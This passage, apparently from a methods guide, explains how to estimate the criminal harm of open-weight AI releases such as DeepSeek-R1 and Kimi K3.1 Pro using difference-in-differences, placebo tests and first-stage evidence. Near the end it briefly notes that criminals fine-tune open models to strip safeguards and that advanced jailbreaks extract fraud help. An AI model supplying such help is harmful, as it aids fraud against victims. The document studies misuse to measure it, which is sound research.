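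This affects which cases reach NCMEC. A company that runs a closed image service can report a user for trying to make such an image. Someone who makes one with a downloaded model will usually appear in the records only if they later upload it to a service that detects it.

For example, suppose that criminals use closed models in 100 cases a month, and the developers detect and publish 30% of them. An open-weight model then comes out. It replaces closed models in 40 of the 100 cases and leads to 20 new ones, and investigators trace only 5% of the cases that involve it.

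| | Real cases before | Recorded before | Real cases after | Recorded after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed models | 100 | 30 | 60 | 18 |
| The open-weight model | 0 | 0 | 60 | 3 |
| Total | 100 | 30 | 120 | 21 |

Real cases rise by 20% while recorded cases fall by 30%. After its release, the open-weight model is involved in half of the real cases but only one in seven of the recorded ones. Dividing its three recorded cases by the 5% detection rate would give the true figure of 60, but in practice nobody knows that rate. An analyst who assumed 10% would estimate 30 cases, and one who assumed 1% would estimate 300.

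The incident databases seem to have the same bias. In Atherton's list of 148 new entries, several titles name ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok, and none names an open-weight language model. However, many titles name no model, and closed services also have many users. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares AI incidents with companies' filings to the US financial regulator, warns that the databases over-represent large, English-speaking companies. OpenAI, which makes no such filings, was linked to more incidents than every filing company except Alphabet, Google's parent.

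Recorded misuse of closed models can also rise or fall while actual misuse stays the same. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* notes that the number of accounts Anthropic bans reflects its investment in detection. TIME reports that the EU's AI Act and a California law, SB 53, now require developers to report certain serious incidents. These rules will probably add more cases involving closed models than open ones, because closed-model developers are the ones who can see the misuse.

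Investigators sometimes discover open-weight use, as TeamT5 did when it obtained hackers' scripts and logs. An attacker who runs a model on a badly secured server may even leave more evidence than one who uses a chatbot. But these discoveries depend on particular investigations, so they can't provide a steady monthly count.

### Choosing a data source

The main kinds of data differ in how quickly cases appear, who decides that AI was involved, and how stable the coverage is.

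| Source | Lag | Who applies the AI label | What can change the coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident databases | Weeks to years | Journalists, then editors or software | Press interest and searches for old cases |
| Police and fraud reports | Until the victim notices and complains | Victims, who often can't tell | New forms, laws and reporting sites |
| Security companies' detections | Very short, though publication can take months | The company's software | New customers and better detectors |
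| Forum archives | Almost none | Researchers, through their search terms | Forums closing or moving to private channels |
| Closed developers' misuse reports | Until the developer finds and publishes the case | The developer, from its logs | Spending on detection and decisions about what to publish |

Total fraud or hacking reports are often the best starting point for estimating the harm from an open-weight release, because they include victims' complaints regardless of which model the criminal used. Their weakness is that AI-assisted cases may be a small part of the total. Forum archives are better evidence of when criminals started using a model, but they don't measure the damage done with it.

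The analyst should list every known change in each source's rules and split its counts by submitter. A chart of NCMEC's AI-linked reports with one line per company would have shown immediately that Amazon was unusual.

AI-text detectors avoid some of these problems. A researcher with an archive of malicious emails can run the same detector on old and new messages, so press attention cannot affect the labels. The detector does make mistakes, but the researcher can estimate how often by running it on emails from before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. Hardly any criminals were using language models to write emails then, so nearly everything that the detector flags is a false positive. The share of emails written by AI in a later month is then

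**q = (m − f) / (s − f)**

where m is the share that the detector flags in that month, f is the share it flagged in the older emails, and s is the share of AI-written emails that it catches. If it flags 12% of emails now, flagged 3% in 2022 and catches 80% of AI-written ones, then q = 0.09 / 0.77, or about 12%.

The value of s can change when a new model comes out, because a detector trained on text from older models may miss text from the new one. Suppose AI writes 12% of malicious emails both before and after a release, but half of the criminals using AI switch to the new open-weight model, and the detector catches only 40% of its text. The estimate would drop from 12% to about 9%. Testing the detector on text from the new model would reveal the problem, but the result may not hold for criminals who fine-tune the model or edit its output.

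The false-positive rate can also drift, for example when honest and criminal senders adopt new templates or grammar software. Researchers can't measure it again on recent emails, because no later period is free of AI-written text. If it rose from 3% to 5%, the formula would give an AI share of 2.6% even if none of the emails were AI-written. Slow drift wouldn't produce a jump on the release date, but an analyst could mistake it for gradual uptake.

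## Building a difference-in-differences study

Slow drift in an AI-text detector, a new reporting form, or a burst of press coverage can change incident counts without changing harm. Such changes often affect many kinds of incident at once. Difference-in-differences can remove them by taking the change in incidents exposed to the release and subtracting the change in a comparison group of incidents the release did not affect. It estimates the counterfactual from what happened to the comparison group in the same weeks, whereas an interrupted time series extends the earlier trend.

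### Two groups and two periods

Suppose people record 200 incidents of the kind a model could help with in the six months before its release and 260 in the six months after. Over the same periods, incidents that the model could not help with go from 100 to 115. If A stands for the exposed group, B for the comparison group, and 0 and 1 for before and after, the estimated effect is

**(A₁ − A₀) − (B₁ − B₀) = (260 − 200) − (115 − 100) = 45**

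The estimate relies on parallel trends, the assumption that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the release. Here that means the exposed group would also have gained 15 incidents and reached 215.

"Alike" could also mean in the same proportion. The comparison group grew by 15%, and 15% growth would have taken the exposed group from 200 to 230. The effect is then 30 incidents, or 13%:

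**(A₁ / A₀) / (B₁ / B₀) = 1.30 / 1.15 ≈ 1.13**

With weekly data and several groups, analysts usually get the same estimate from a regression:

**log Y(g, t) = α(g) + λ(t) + τD(g, t) + ε(g, t)**

Y(g, t) is the number of incidents in group g in week t. The group effect α(g) absorbs permanent differences between groups, and the week effect λ(t) absorbs anything that changes incidents in every group by the same proportion that week. D(g, t) is 1 for the exposed group after the release and 0 otherwise, so τ is the effect of the release. In the example, τ is about 0.123, and e^0.123 − 1 gives the 13%. Using Y instead of log Y would give the 45.

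### Choosing the scale

The two versions of parallel trends can both hold only if the groups start at the same size or the comparison group doesn't change. Otherwise the analyst has to choose between them, and in this example one choice gives an estimated effect 50% larger than the other. An analyst who calculates both before choosing can favor the result they expected.

There is a good reason to compare reported incidents by proportion. The reporting rate multiplies the number of real incidents, so if it changes by the same proportion in both groups, the change cancels when the analyst divides one group's after-to-before ratio by the other's. It does not cancel when the analyst subtracts one group's change from the other's. For example, if the reporting rate rose by 15% in both groups and nothing else changed, reports would go from 200 to 230 in one group and from 100 to 115 in the other.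 Dividing the ratios would correctly show no effect, but subtracting the changes would show 15 extra incidents that never happened. Subtraction is better when a disturbance adds about the same number of reports to every group, as might happen when a new police force joins the scheme and adds a few reports of each kind.

*When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?* (2020) shows that parallel trends holds on every scale only if a similar condition holds for the whole distribution of outcomes without the release, not just the average. Random assignment would guarantee this, but model releases aren't randomly assigned to kinds of crime. The paper also provides tests that can warn an analyst when the scale matters. The analyst should still write down the scale and the reason for it before seeing any post-release data.

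### A third difference

The exposed group may have been growing faster than the comparison group even without the release. Suppose that in the same months a year earlier, exposed incidents rose from 160 to 184 (15%) and comparison incidents rose from 90 to 99 (10%). The exposed group then outgrew the comparison group by a factor of 1.15 / 1.10, or about 1.045. Dividing the estimate of 1.13 by this factor gives about 1.08, an effect of about 8%.

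| What the analyst assumes | Exposed incidents without the release | Effect of the release |
|---|---|---|
| Both groups gain the same number | 215 | 45 (21%) |
| Both groups grow by the same proportion | 230 | 30 (13%) |
| The exposed group outgrows the other by as much as it did last year | 240 | 20 (8%) |

The last row is a triple difference. It removes seasonal patterns that affect only one group, such as the rise in romance scams around Valentine's Day. The estimate may be biased if the previous year was unusual or had its own model release.

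An analyst can also calculate how badly the assumption would have to fail to overturn the result. If the exposed group's natural advantage was twice as large this year as last, the effect shrinks to about 3%, and if it was about 2.8 times as large, the effect disappears. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2022) treats possible violations of parallel trends as one of the three main strands of recent work on the method, along with events that happen at different times and new ways of judging uncertainty.

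Each extra difference also adds random variation. If incidents occur independently, the 95% interval is about −18% to +57% for the 13% estimate and about −33% to +75% for the triple difference. A real study needs many more incidents.

### ChatGPT and Stack Overflow

The arithmetic is simple, but it requires a comparison group that the release did not affect. ChatGPT's release provided one because OpenAI did not offer the service everywhere. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) used this difference in access to measure the release's effect on Stack Overflow, the largest site where programmers ask and answer questions.

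One study of ChatGPT's release compared weekly posts on Stack Overflow with posts on four other sites. Two were the Russian version of Stack Overflow and a Chinese equivalent, Segmentfault, because ChatGPT was officially unavailable in Russia and China. The other two covered university and research mathematics, where the free version of ChatGPT was weak, scoring in the bottom fifth on advanced high-school mathematics exams. The data run from January 2022 to May 2023, covering 48 weeks before the release and 25 after.

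Their regression is the one above with logged posts, and it gives τ = −0.163, an average fall of 15%. The reported standard error implies a range of roughly 5% to 24%. Their separate estimates for each week show a steady decline that appears about eight weeks after the release and levels off at around 25% by the end of April 2023. Stack Overflow's own weekly posts fell from about 60,000 to 40,000, so a before-and-after comparison would have given a fall of a third.

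Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues checked the weeks before the release for signs that the sites were already diverging, and added separate trends for each site. They report similar results for longer windows and other ways of transforming the counts. An earlier version, *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023), used data from 2019 onwards and found a fall of 15.6%. It also reports similar results with raw counts, the relevant check when choosing between levels and proportions.

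The comparison sites were not completely unaffected. Some Russian and Chinese programmers reached ChatGPT through VPNs, which hide a user's location, and some mathematicians probably tried it too. This is spillover, an effect of the release on the comparison group. In general,

**estimate = effect on the exposed group − effect on the comparison group**

If ChatGPT also reduced posting on the other sites, the estimate is too small, so del Rio-Chanona and colleagues treat the 25% as a lower bound.

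A remaining weakness is that only one site was exposed, so anything else that happened to Stack Overflow alone in the winter of 2022–23 would look like an effect of ChatGPT. For example, the site banned answers written by ChatGPT within a week of its release. That ban was a response to ChatGPT, so it is a mediator and belongs in the total effect, but changes unrelated to ChatGPT would not belong there.

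*The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* (Burtch, Lee and Chen, 2024) supports the overall result. According to del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, it used a different method of constructing the comparison and found a fall of about 20% within 15 weeks. The two studies differ on who stopped posting. Burtch and colleagues found a sharp drop among new users, while del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found a drop of about 8% among new users and more than 20% among people who had posted up to 100 times. The choice of comparison seems to have affected this breakdown much more than the total.

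### Why open weights are harder

OpenAI could refuse customers in Russia because it ran the service. A developer that publishes weights has no similar control. Anyone who downloads a copy can pass it on, so DeepSeek could not have released R1's weights in Spain while keeping them out of Portugal.

Open-weight models also helped end the Stack Overflow comparison. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues had posting data up to spring 2024 but ended their regression in May 2023. By then, open models and models available in Russia and China had become as good as ChatGPT or better, and AI had improved at mathematics, so the Russian, Chinese and mathematics sites used for comparison were "no longer valid counterfactuals".

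Harm can also occur in a different country from the model's use. Someone in Moscow who can't reach ChatGPT posts on the Russian site, so exposure and outcome happen in the same place. But a fraudster in one country can use a model to rob people in another, and national crime figures usually record where the victim lives.

### Candidate comparison groups

Without a group of countries that lacked the weights, an analyst has to look for incidents that the weights were unlikely to affect.

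| Comparison group | Would it have changed in parallel? | How the release could affect it |
|---|---|---|
| Harms the model can't help with, such as card skimming | Plausible if victims report both on the same form | Offenders may switch from one crime to the other |
| Harm in languages the model handles badly | Doubtful, because scams, banks and police differ | Translation tools can carry the model's output into other languages |
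| Tasks that closed services already allow | Plausible while their safeguards stay the same | Open weights may be cheaper and more private for these tasks too |
| Offenders without the hardware to run the model | Doubtful, because well-equipped groups differ in many ways | They can rent access or use smaller versions |
| Countries that blocked DeepSeek's app | Plausible for similar countries | The weights reached them as well |

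Comparing different **kinds of harm** is the most practical of these, because one organisation often records all of them. But offenders switching between crimes can create a large false effect. Suppose a release leads offenders to give up 10 card-skimming jobs a month and run 10 more text scams instead. Total crime stays the same, but the estimated effect is 20 crimes a month, because text scams (the exposed group) rise by 10 and card skimming (the comparison group) falls by 10. This bias is in the opposite direction to the spillover on Stack Overflow, which made the estimated effect too small. Offenders may be switching if the comparison group falls just as the exposed group rises.

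**Language** is a better guide to exposure than the offender's address, because a scam written in Thai reaches Thai speakers wherever the sender lives. Meta lists eight supported languages for Llama 3.1, including Thai, so an analyst could compare scams in Thai with those in a neighbouring language that is not on the list. But closed models already wrote reasonable Thai in July 2024, so the comparison would measure the marginal effect of the weights only if Llama gave scammers something in Thai that ChatGPT did not.

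Comparing **refused and allowed tasks** comes closest to the marginal effect. For example, closed image services mostly refuse to make sexual images of real people but will make a picture of a product that a fake shop doesn't have. If open weights matter because no provider can refuse a request, harm from refused tasks should rise more after a release than harm from allowed ones. But a change in closed safeguards affects only one group, so if they did tighten around January 2025, this comparison would also understate R1's effect. Crime records rarely show which tasks an offender needed help with.

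Hardware is the least promising basis for comparison, because crime records don't list the offender's computer. An analyst could check whether forum members who mentioned owning powerful graphics chips before the release adopted the model faster, but this could provide evidence about adoption, not about harm to victims.

The **app blocks** are less useful than they look because they applied only to the service that DeepSeek ran itself. Italy's data protection authority moved to block DeepSeek's app at the end of January 2025, and South Korea's regulator suspended new downloads from mid-February to late April. People in both countries could still download R1's weights from Hugging Face or use them through another company's servers.

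Italy and Spain both had the weights, but only Spain had the app. If the weights did equal harm in both countries, comparing the two cancels out that harm and leaves only the effect of the app. The comparison could still be informative, because if fraud rose equally in both countries after R1, the app is an unlikely cause. But Italy's block was also incomplete. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues cite evidence that use of VPNs and Tor, another tool for hiding a user's location, spiked after Italy blocked ChatGPT in 2023. South Korea's suspension also left the app working for people who already had it.

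### Exposure as a matter of degree

Few harms are completely exposed to a language model or completely untouched by it. An analyst can give each type of harm a score E(g) between 0 and 1 and replace the yes-or-no variable in the regression:

**log Y(g, t) = α(g) + λ(t) + τE(g)P(t) + ε(g, t)**

P(t) is 1 after the release and 0 before, and τ is the effect on a fully exposed harm. In the example, the fully exposed group grew by 30% and the unexposed one by 15%. A half-exposed group should grow by about 22%, for example from 150 to 183 incidents. If it grew by 40%, either the exposure scores are wrong or something other than the model is causing the increase. Including partly exposed groups makes it harder to mistake another cause for the model's effect, since that cause would have to produce the same pattern across all the groups.

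Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues estimated ChatGPT's effect on Stack Overflow posts separately for 69 programming languages and compared it with the number of projects in each language on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Posts about languages with more projects, on which ChatGPT had more training data, fell more steeply (a correlation of −0.45). They used GitHub data from before June 2021, so ChatGPT could not have affected the exposure measure. Scores for harm need the same protection, because if an analyst assigns them after seeing which crimes rose, the regression will show an effect even if the release had none.

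Callaway, Goodman-Bacon and Sant'Anna showed in *Difference-in-Differences with a Continuous Treatment* (2021) that ordinary parallel trends is enough to compare each exposed group with an unexposed one. Comparing half-exposed with fully exposed groups also requires that the half-exposed groups would have responded as the fully exposed ones did, had they been fully exposed. This could easily be false. If fraudsters adopt new tools faster than hackers, and fraud happens to have the higher exposure score, the estimated effect of exposure will partly reflect that difference in adoption speed.

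### Pooling several releases

A change in harm after a single release could be due to something else that happened that month. Combining several releases helps, because an unrelated event is unlikely to coincide with all of them. For example, the first good open-weight image model, voice-cloning model and hacking model came out at different times and should have affected different crimes.

The usual regression with group and week effects can give badly wrong estimates here, because it partly compares groups affected by a later release with groups already affected by an earlier one. Suppose an image model comes out and its effect on image abuse grows by 2 incidents a month. Twelve months later, a language model comes out and immediately raises phishing by 10 incidents a month. Without either model, each crime would have stayed at 100 incidents a month. The following table uses the six months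 before and after the language model's release.

| | Average before | Average after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing (exposed to the new language model) | 100 | 110 | +10 |
| Image abuse (exposed to the earlier image model) | 118 | 130 | +12 |
| Difference-in-differences | | | −2 |

The language model raised phishing by 10 incidents a month, but its estimated effect is a slight reduction. This is because the earlier model was still spreading, and the calculation subtracts the growth in phishing it caused as if it were a background trend. The full regression averages this comparison with better ones, so the result can be anywhere from badly biased to nearly right, depending on the release dates. The problem would vanish if effects appeared at once and stayed constant, but criminals seem to adopt open-weight models gradually.

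Newer estimators avoid this by comparing affected groups only with groups that no release has affected yet. They calculate a separate effect for each group and date, then average the results with weights that the analyst chooses. Sun and Abraham (2021) developed one such estimator for studies that estimate a separate effect for each week after an event. In the example, the analyst would have to replace image abuse with a third crime, such as card skimming, which stayed at 100. The estimate would then be +10.

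These methods work best when each group goes from unaffected to affected once. General-purpose language models don't fit this pattern well because Llama 3.1 405B, R1 and K3 all help with much the same crimes. Later releases affect groups that earlier ones have already affected, and fewer unaffected groups remain. A study can more realistically estimate the combined effect of open-weight language models as their abilities grow, or pool only the releases that first made a particular crime easier.

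### Kimi K3.1 Pro

When Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it provided a rare measurement of how much two versions of a model differed in one dangerous ability. According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company removed hacking material from an intermediate stage of training and from the simulated tasks it used for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, but kept the general coding material. The model scored 81.0% on the company's hacking test with the filter and 90.5% without it, so the filtered version failed twice as often.

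An analyst might hope to treat hacking as less exposed and fraud, which the filter did not cover, as fully exposed. If hacking then rose less than fraud after K3.1 Pro's release, the filter might be the reason.

The main problem with this design is that nobody outside Moonshot appears to have the unfiltered version, so no group of offenders can serve as the comparison for the filter. The analyst would have to compare hacking with fraud instead, and the two crimes differ in many ways unrelated to the filter.

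The filter also left a lot of hacking ability in place. K3.1 Pro scored 74.7% on ExploitBench, according to Moonshot's results in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, an article about the release of the weights on the Chinese technology site IT之家. K3 scored 32.2% in the British and American test. The set-ups may have differed, but a gap that large suggests that K3.1 Pro increased what offenders could do with open weights.

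Offenders may also have had a better model available. In the same table, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017, a version of another Chinese model, scored 85.7% on Moonshot's hacking test, above the filtered K3.1 Pro, while GLM-5.3 scored 57.1%. If hackers could download the DeepSeek version, K3.1 Pro's marginal effect on hacking may be small, with or without the filter. Moonshot said that it aimed not to release open weights that would extend the "absolute frontier of cyber capability". If it succeeded, K3.1 Pro's release is a poor way to estimate the effect of a more dangerous release.

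Even a perfect comparison would have little to detect. If the unfiltered model would have raised hacking by 20%, and harm is proportional to the test score, the filtered version would raise it by 17.9%, a difference of about 2 percentage points. Some harms may instead depend on a threshold, such as the ability to finish a working exploit, and the filter could matter much more for those. Moonshot's overall score doesn't show where such a threshold might be.

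The release timing also complicates the study. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that the model reached Moonshot's API on 23 October and that the weights followed on 4 November, with API prices a third lower than K3's. The 12-day gap is about as short as K3's. The week before the launch, China proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malicious software. If the ban takes effect while offenders are adopting K3.1 Pro, it could also affect the supply of hacking tools.

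The filter is more useful in a laboratory. Moonshot could let an independent tester randomly assign volunteers to either version, without telling them which, and record how far they got with a simulated attack. This would measure how much the filter reduces a person's ability to hack. An analyst could use the result to set exposure scores.

### A specification for DeepSeek-R1

R1 is a better subject than Llama 3.1 405B, mainly because there is evidence that offenders used R1. The design below estimates the effect of publishing R1's weights on fraud, including any effect through competitors' responses.

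| Part of the study | Choice | What would make it fail |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Weekly fraud complaints to one national body, by type and by date of the fraud, whether or not they mention AI | A new form, law or reporting partner that affects some types of fraud more than others |
| Groups | About a dozen types of fraud, each with an exposure score | Nearly equal scores, or offenders switching between types |
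| Window | 22 July 2024 to 20 July 2025, with R1's release on 20 January in the middle | Other models still spreading during the window |
| Third difference | The 52 weeks before that, from 24 July 2023 | An unusual year for one type of fraud |
| First stage | Forum threads about each type of fraud that mention using DeepSeek | No rise after the release, or none that follows the scores |

The analyst should download the complaints long after July 2025, so that slow reports have arrived and a correction for delays is unnecessary. The result is a triple difference in regression form:

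**log Y(g, t) = α(g, year) + κ(g, half) + λ(t) + τE(g)P(t) + ε(g, t)**

Here α lets each type of fraud have a different level in each of the two years. κ lets each type be seasonally higher or lower in the half-year that starts in January, by the same proportion in both years. P(t) is 1 from 20 January 2025 onwards. The analyst should also estimate a separate effect for each month, as del Rio-Chanona and colleagues did for each week, to see whether exposed types were already diverging from the others before January 2025.

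To set E(g), testers who have not seen the fraud data would attempt typical tasks for each type of fraud, both with R1 and with the best tools available on 19 January 2025, including the public versions of closed models with their safeguards on. E(g) is the difference in success rates, so if ChatGPT already did everything a romance scammer needed, romance scams would score zero however well R1 performed. Some romance scammers were already using mainstream products, so many scores may be close to zero. If so, the study could not estimate much, and the analyst would know this before collecting any fraud data.

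Llama 3.1 405B is the most serious threat to the window, because it came out on the window's second day. Suppose criminal use of 405B grew steadily for 26 weeks until it added 10% to exposed fraud, then held there while R1 followed the same path. 405B would add 5% on average in the half-year before R1. In the half-year after, 405B would add 10% and R1 would add 5% on average. The regression would estimate R1's effect at about 10 points, twice its true average. A separate exposure score for 405B might distinguish the two effects, but only if the models helped with different frauds. Otherwise the analyst should report their combined effect.

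The first stage is evidence that the release changed which models offenders used. In the forum archive that Hughes and colleagues used, the analyst could search for mentions of DeepSeek in each type of fraud, and should do so before looking at the complaints. Forum posts are an imperfect measure because people also discuss tools they never use. If mentions don't rise, a rise in fraud is more likely to have another cause.

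The first stage can also show whether the size of an estimate is believable. Suppose the share of offenders using open-weight models rises by 20 points in exposed frauds and 5 points in the others, a difference of 15 points, and exposed fraud rises by 13%. If everyone started out committing the same number of frauds, the offenders who switched must have increased theirs by about 87% (0.13 / 0.15). That is a large increase, but possible for someone sending automated messages. If the difference in use were only 3 points, they would have had to commit more than five times as many frauds, and another cause would be more plausible. Economists call this calculation a fuzzy difference-in-differences, the subject of *Design-Based Inference for Fuzzy Difference-in-Differences* (2026). It assumes that the release affects fraud only through offenders' use of open-weight models. If OpenAI cut its prices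 because of R1, some of the extra fraud came through ChatGPT, and the calculation overstates how much the switchers increased their fraud.

An analyst could move the same design back 26 weeks to study Llama 3.1 405B, but the study would be weaker. Few offenders could run the full model, and Mistral published a comparable one the next day. The third difference would also be biased, because Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023, almost exactly a year before. Any harm Llama 2 caused would look like part of the normal seasonal pattern, and the regression would subtract it from the estimated effect of 405B.

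## Testing the result and reading a null finding

The R1 design will produce an estimate and a standard error even if R1 had no effect on fraud. Four checks can expose a false result. The analyst examines trends before the release, then reruns the study on placebo dates (when no relevant model came out) and on placebo outcomes (which no model could affect). The fourth check is the first stage, which the R1 design already includes. Luu and Samuel report none of these checks for their ChatGPT estimate.

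### Trends before the release

Analysts can't test the parallel trends assumption directly, so they test whether the groups moved together before the release. They usually estimate the gap between exposed and comparison groups in each earlier month, relative to the month just before the release, and accept the design if none of these gaps differs significantly from zero. The design would fail this test if the gap was already climbing steadily, for example because frauds with high exposure scores were growing faster than the others in autumn 2024.

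Finding no difference in slope before the release is weak evidence that the two series share a trend, because noise can hide a large drift. Suppose there are about 100 exposed frauds and 100 comparison frauds a month, and the exposed ones grow 1% a month faster for reasons unrelated to AI. In a study with 12 months on each side of the release, this drift alone produces a false effect of about 13%. A test for a difference in slope over the 12 earlier months would detect the drift about one time in seven, while the false effect would be statistically significant more than half the time.

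*Pre-test with Caution* (Roth, 2022) found that this problem is common in published economics. Roth searched three leading journals for papers that plotted such gaps, and could use the data from 12 of them. For each one, he simulated a steady drift that the usual test would catch half the time. In the worst case, the 95% interval contained the true effect only 24% of the time, and the bias was larger than the effect the paper had reported. None of the 12 papers discussed how large a drift its data could rule out. Roth notes that journals may favour papers with insignificant pre-trends, so his sample may contain an unusual number of weak tests.

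The bias can even be larger when the design passes the test. Every gap is measured relative to the last month before the release. If exposed fraud is drifting upwards but happens to be low in that month, the earlier rise is harder to see and the design can pass. The low month also makes every later month look high by comparison. In most of Roth's simulations, the bias was larger among the datasets that passed than among all datasets.

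A longer earlier period helps, partly because a difference in trends has had more time to emerge, according to a post on the World Bank's Development Impact blog. But Roth points out that distant periods are not very informative if the groups would diverge only because of recent events. Fraud data from 2015 are poor evidence about whether two types of fraud would have diverged in 2025, when closed models were improving quickly.

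Another remedy is to require the analyst to show that the earlier difference in trends was negligible, and *Testing for equivalence of pre-trends in Difference-in-Differences estimation* (2023) develops tests for this. In the example above, even if the estimated difference in slope were exactly zero, the data could rule out only drifts steeper than about 1.9% a month. A drift that steep would produce a false effect of about 26%, so the design would fail any sensible version of this test.

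### How large a departure would overturn the result

*A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends* (Rambachan and Roth, 2023) replaces the yes-or-no test with an assumed limit on how far the groups could have diverged after the release. From one period to the next, the divergence can be at most M̄ times the largest that occurred between consecutive periods before the release. Setting M̄ to zero gives ordinary parallel trends. The confidence interval for the effect widens as M̄ increases, and the breakdown value is the M̄ at which the interval first includes zero.

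Their main example is a cut in France's value-added tax on sit-down restaurants in 2009. Restaurants and the comparison firms had already diverged somewhat between 2006 and 2007, so the design failed the usual test. With M̄ = 1, the tax cut still appears to have raised restaurants' profits by between 7% and 36% in the first year, and the breakdown value is about 2. The conclusion holds unless, without the tax cut, restaurants would have diverged from other firms by about twice as much as before. Rambachan and Roth acknowledge that this is conceivable, because France was in a severe recession in 2009.

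For the average effect over four years, the interval already includes zero at M̄ = 1, because the groups could have diverged a little more each year. This matters for open weights because offenders seem to adopt them gradually, so most of the effect would appear in the later months, when the allowance for divergence is largest.

The factor of 2.8 calculated earlier for the invented 13% effect is a rough breakdown value, but it ignores random variation, which Rambachan and Roth's method accounts for. The interval for that estimate included zero even assuming exactly parallel trends, so there was no significant result to overturn.

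Their other main restriction suits groups whose outcomes drift apart smoothly. It allows the difference in trends to continue but limits how quickly its slope can change. They applied it to a study of US laws requiring school districts to bargain with teachers' unions. The ordinary estimate suggested that the laws had reduced women's later employment. But it was already falling in the affected states, and when Rambachan and Roth allowed the fall to continue in a straight line, the estimated effect became positive.

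For fraud reports, the first restriction is better for sudden disturbances such as a new complaint form, and the second is better for slow ones such as the growth of online shopping. The analyst should choose between them before seeing the results.

Breakdown values can be low in practice. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026), a study of Google and Reddit, reports 0.30 for daily comments and 0.50 for the number of people commenting. A divergence after the event a third as large as the biggest one before it would be enough to overturn the result for daily comments.

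A high breakdown value can also mislead. *Trading Scope for Credibility in Difference-in-Differences* (2026) describes an estimate, pooled over many groups, that was robust to violations of parallel trends larger than the whole visible pre-trend. Pooling had hidden earlier trends that looked suspect in some groups, and without those groups the effect was close to zero. An analyst of R1 should therefore plot each type of fraud separately before relying on a breakdown value for all of them.

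### Placebo dates and placebo outcomes

In a placebo test, the analyst reruns the study with a false release date, using only data from before the real release. The estimate should be close to zero. If false dates often give estimates as large as the real date does, the method is picking up ordinary fluctuations in fraud.

Ranking the real estimate among the placebo estimates gives a p-value. With 20 placebo dates there are 21 estimates, so the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or 4.8%, when the real estimate is the largest. If one placebo estimate is larger, the p-value is 2/21, or 9.5%.

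Finding 20 good dates is also difficult. With 12 months on each side, 20 consecutive monthly dates need 43 months of data, but neighbouring dates share nearly all their data, so together they provide much less information than 20 independent trials. Twenty windows with no overlap would take 40 years. The dates should also avoid other AI releases. Keeping all 43 months before ChatGPT means starting in May 2019, which puts the pandemic in the middle of the data.

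A placebo outcome is a harm that the model cannot have affected but that reaches the records in the same way. For a fraud study, this could be the theft of cheques from the post, if victims report it on the same national form. The analyst repeats the comparison with these thefts in place of the exposed group and should find no effect. If an effect appears, the form may have changed or, if the placebo outcome fell, offenders may have switched to other crimes. Burglary would be a worse choice because victims usually report it to the police, so burglary counts would not reveal a change to the fraud form.

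In the CyberTipline data, matches with known images of abuse would have made a good placebo outcome, because R1 cannot have created images that investigators had catalogued before its release. Amazon's reports, which came from searching its training data for such matches, rose at least twelvefold between the half-year before R1 and the half-year after. A researcher who checked these reports separately would have found that the "Generative AI" label was unreliable.

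A placebo outcome is reassuring only if its confidence interval is narrow. If victims report only five stolen cheques a month, the analyst could easily miss a doubling, and would learn little about the form from finding no significant change.

### Whether offenders changed models

The first stage fails if offenders don't mention the new model more often after its release, if mentions rose before the release, or if mentions rose equally for exposed and unexposed frauds.

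Searching for "DeepSeek" or "Llama" may miss much of the relevant use, because offenders may know versions fine-tuned to remove safeguards by other names. In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026), researchers worked with law enforcement and policy experts to test models on romance scams, impersonation of chief executives and identity theft. Most models gave little usable help without advanced jailbreaks. The most useful answers came from two open-weight models that had been fine-tuned to remove their safeguards.

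*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of uncensored models in cybercrime, describes how people fine-tune open models, merge several into one and compress them. It reports that Hugging Face hosted over 700,000 language models by June 2024. A search list should therefore include the popular modified versions of each model.

The fraud tests also suggest that any effect could be small, at least where offenders mainly want information. They don't measure the effect of using a model to send thousands of messages, a task where cheap, unmonitored weights might help offenders more.

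The first stage also affects how to read a null result. If offenders adopted R1 and fraud did not rise, that is evidence that R1's marginal effect was small, perhaps because offenders had switched from ChatGPT. If they never adopted it, we can learn little from flat fraud figures about what adoption would do.

### Standard errors with one release

Standard errors that treat months as independent are too small. In *How Much Should We Trust Differences-in-Differences Estimates?*, Bertrand, Duflo and Mullainathan (2004) tested whether randomly invented laws affected women's wages in US states. A 5% test should have found an effect for about 5% of these laws, but conventional standard errors gave a significant effect for up to 45%. This happened because a state with unusually high wages one year tends to have them the next.

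Incident counts are correlated from one month to the next. If half of each month's deviation carries over into the next, a test that assumes independent months, with 12 before the release and 12 after, gives a false alarm about 21% of the time. Counts also vary more than they would if incidents happened independently, because one scam campaign can produce many reports. If this makes their variance four times larger, the two problems together raise the false-alarm rate above 50%.

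Bertrand and colleagues suggest averaging each group's data into one value before the event and one after, which avoids the false precision of treating many similar months as independent observations. This works well with many groups, but when there are few, they recommend comparing the estimate with the distribution of placebo estimates.

When a study has only one exposed group, the usual formula for uncertainty can produce many false alarms. *Inference with few treated units* (Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich, 2025) reports simulations in which one exposed group and 100 comparison groups gave significant results 84% of the time when the true effect was zero. The formula uses the differences among exposed groups to estimate how much they vary. With only one, there are no differences to measure, so it treats that group's average as exact. With five exposed groups, the false-alarm rate was 15%,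 still three times the intended 5%.

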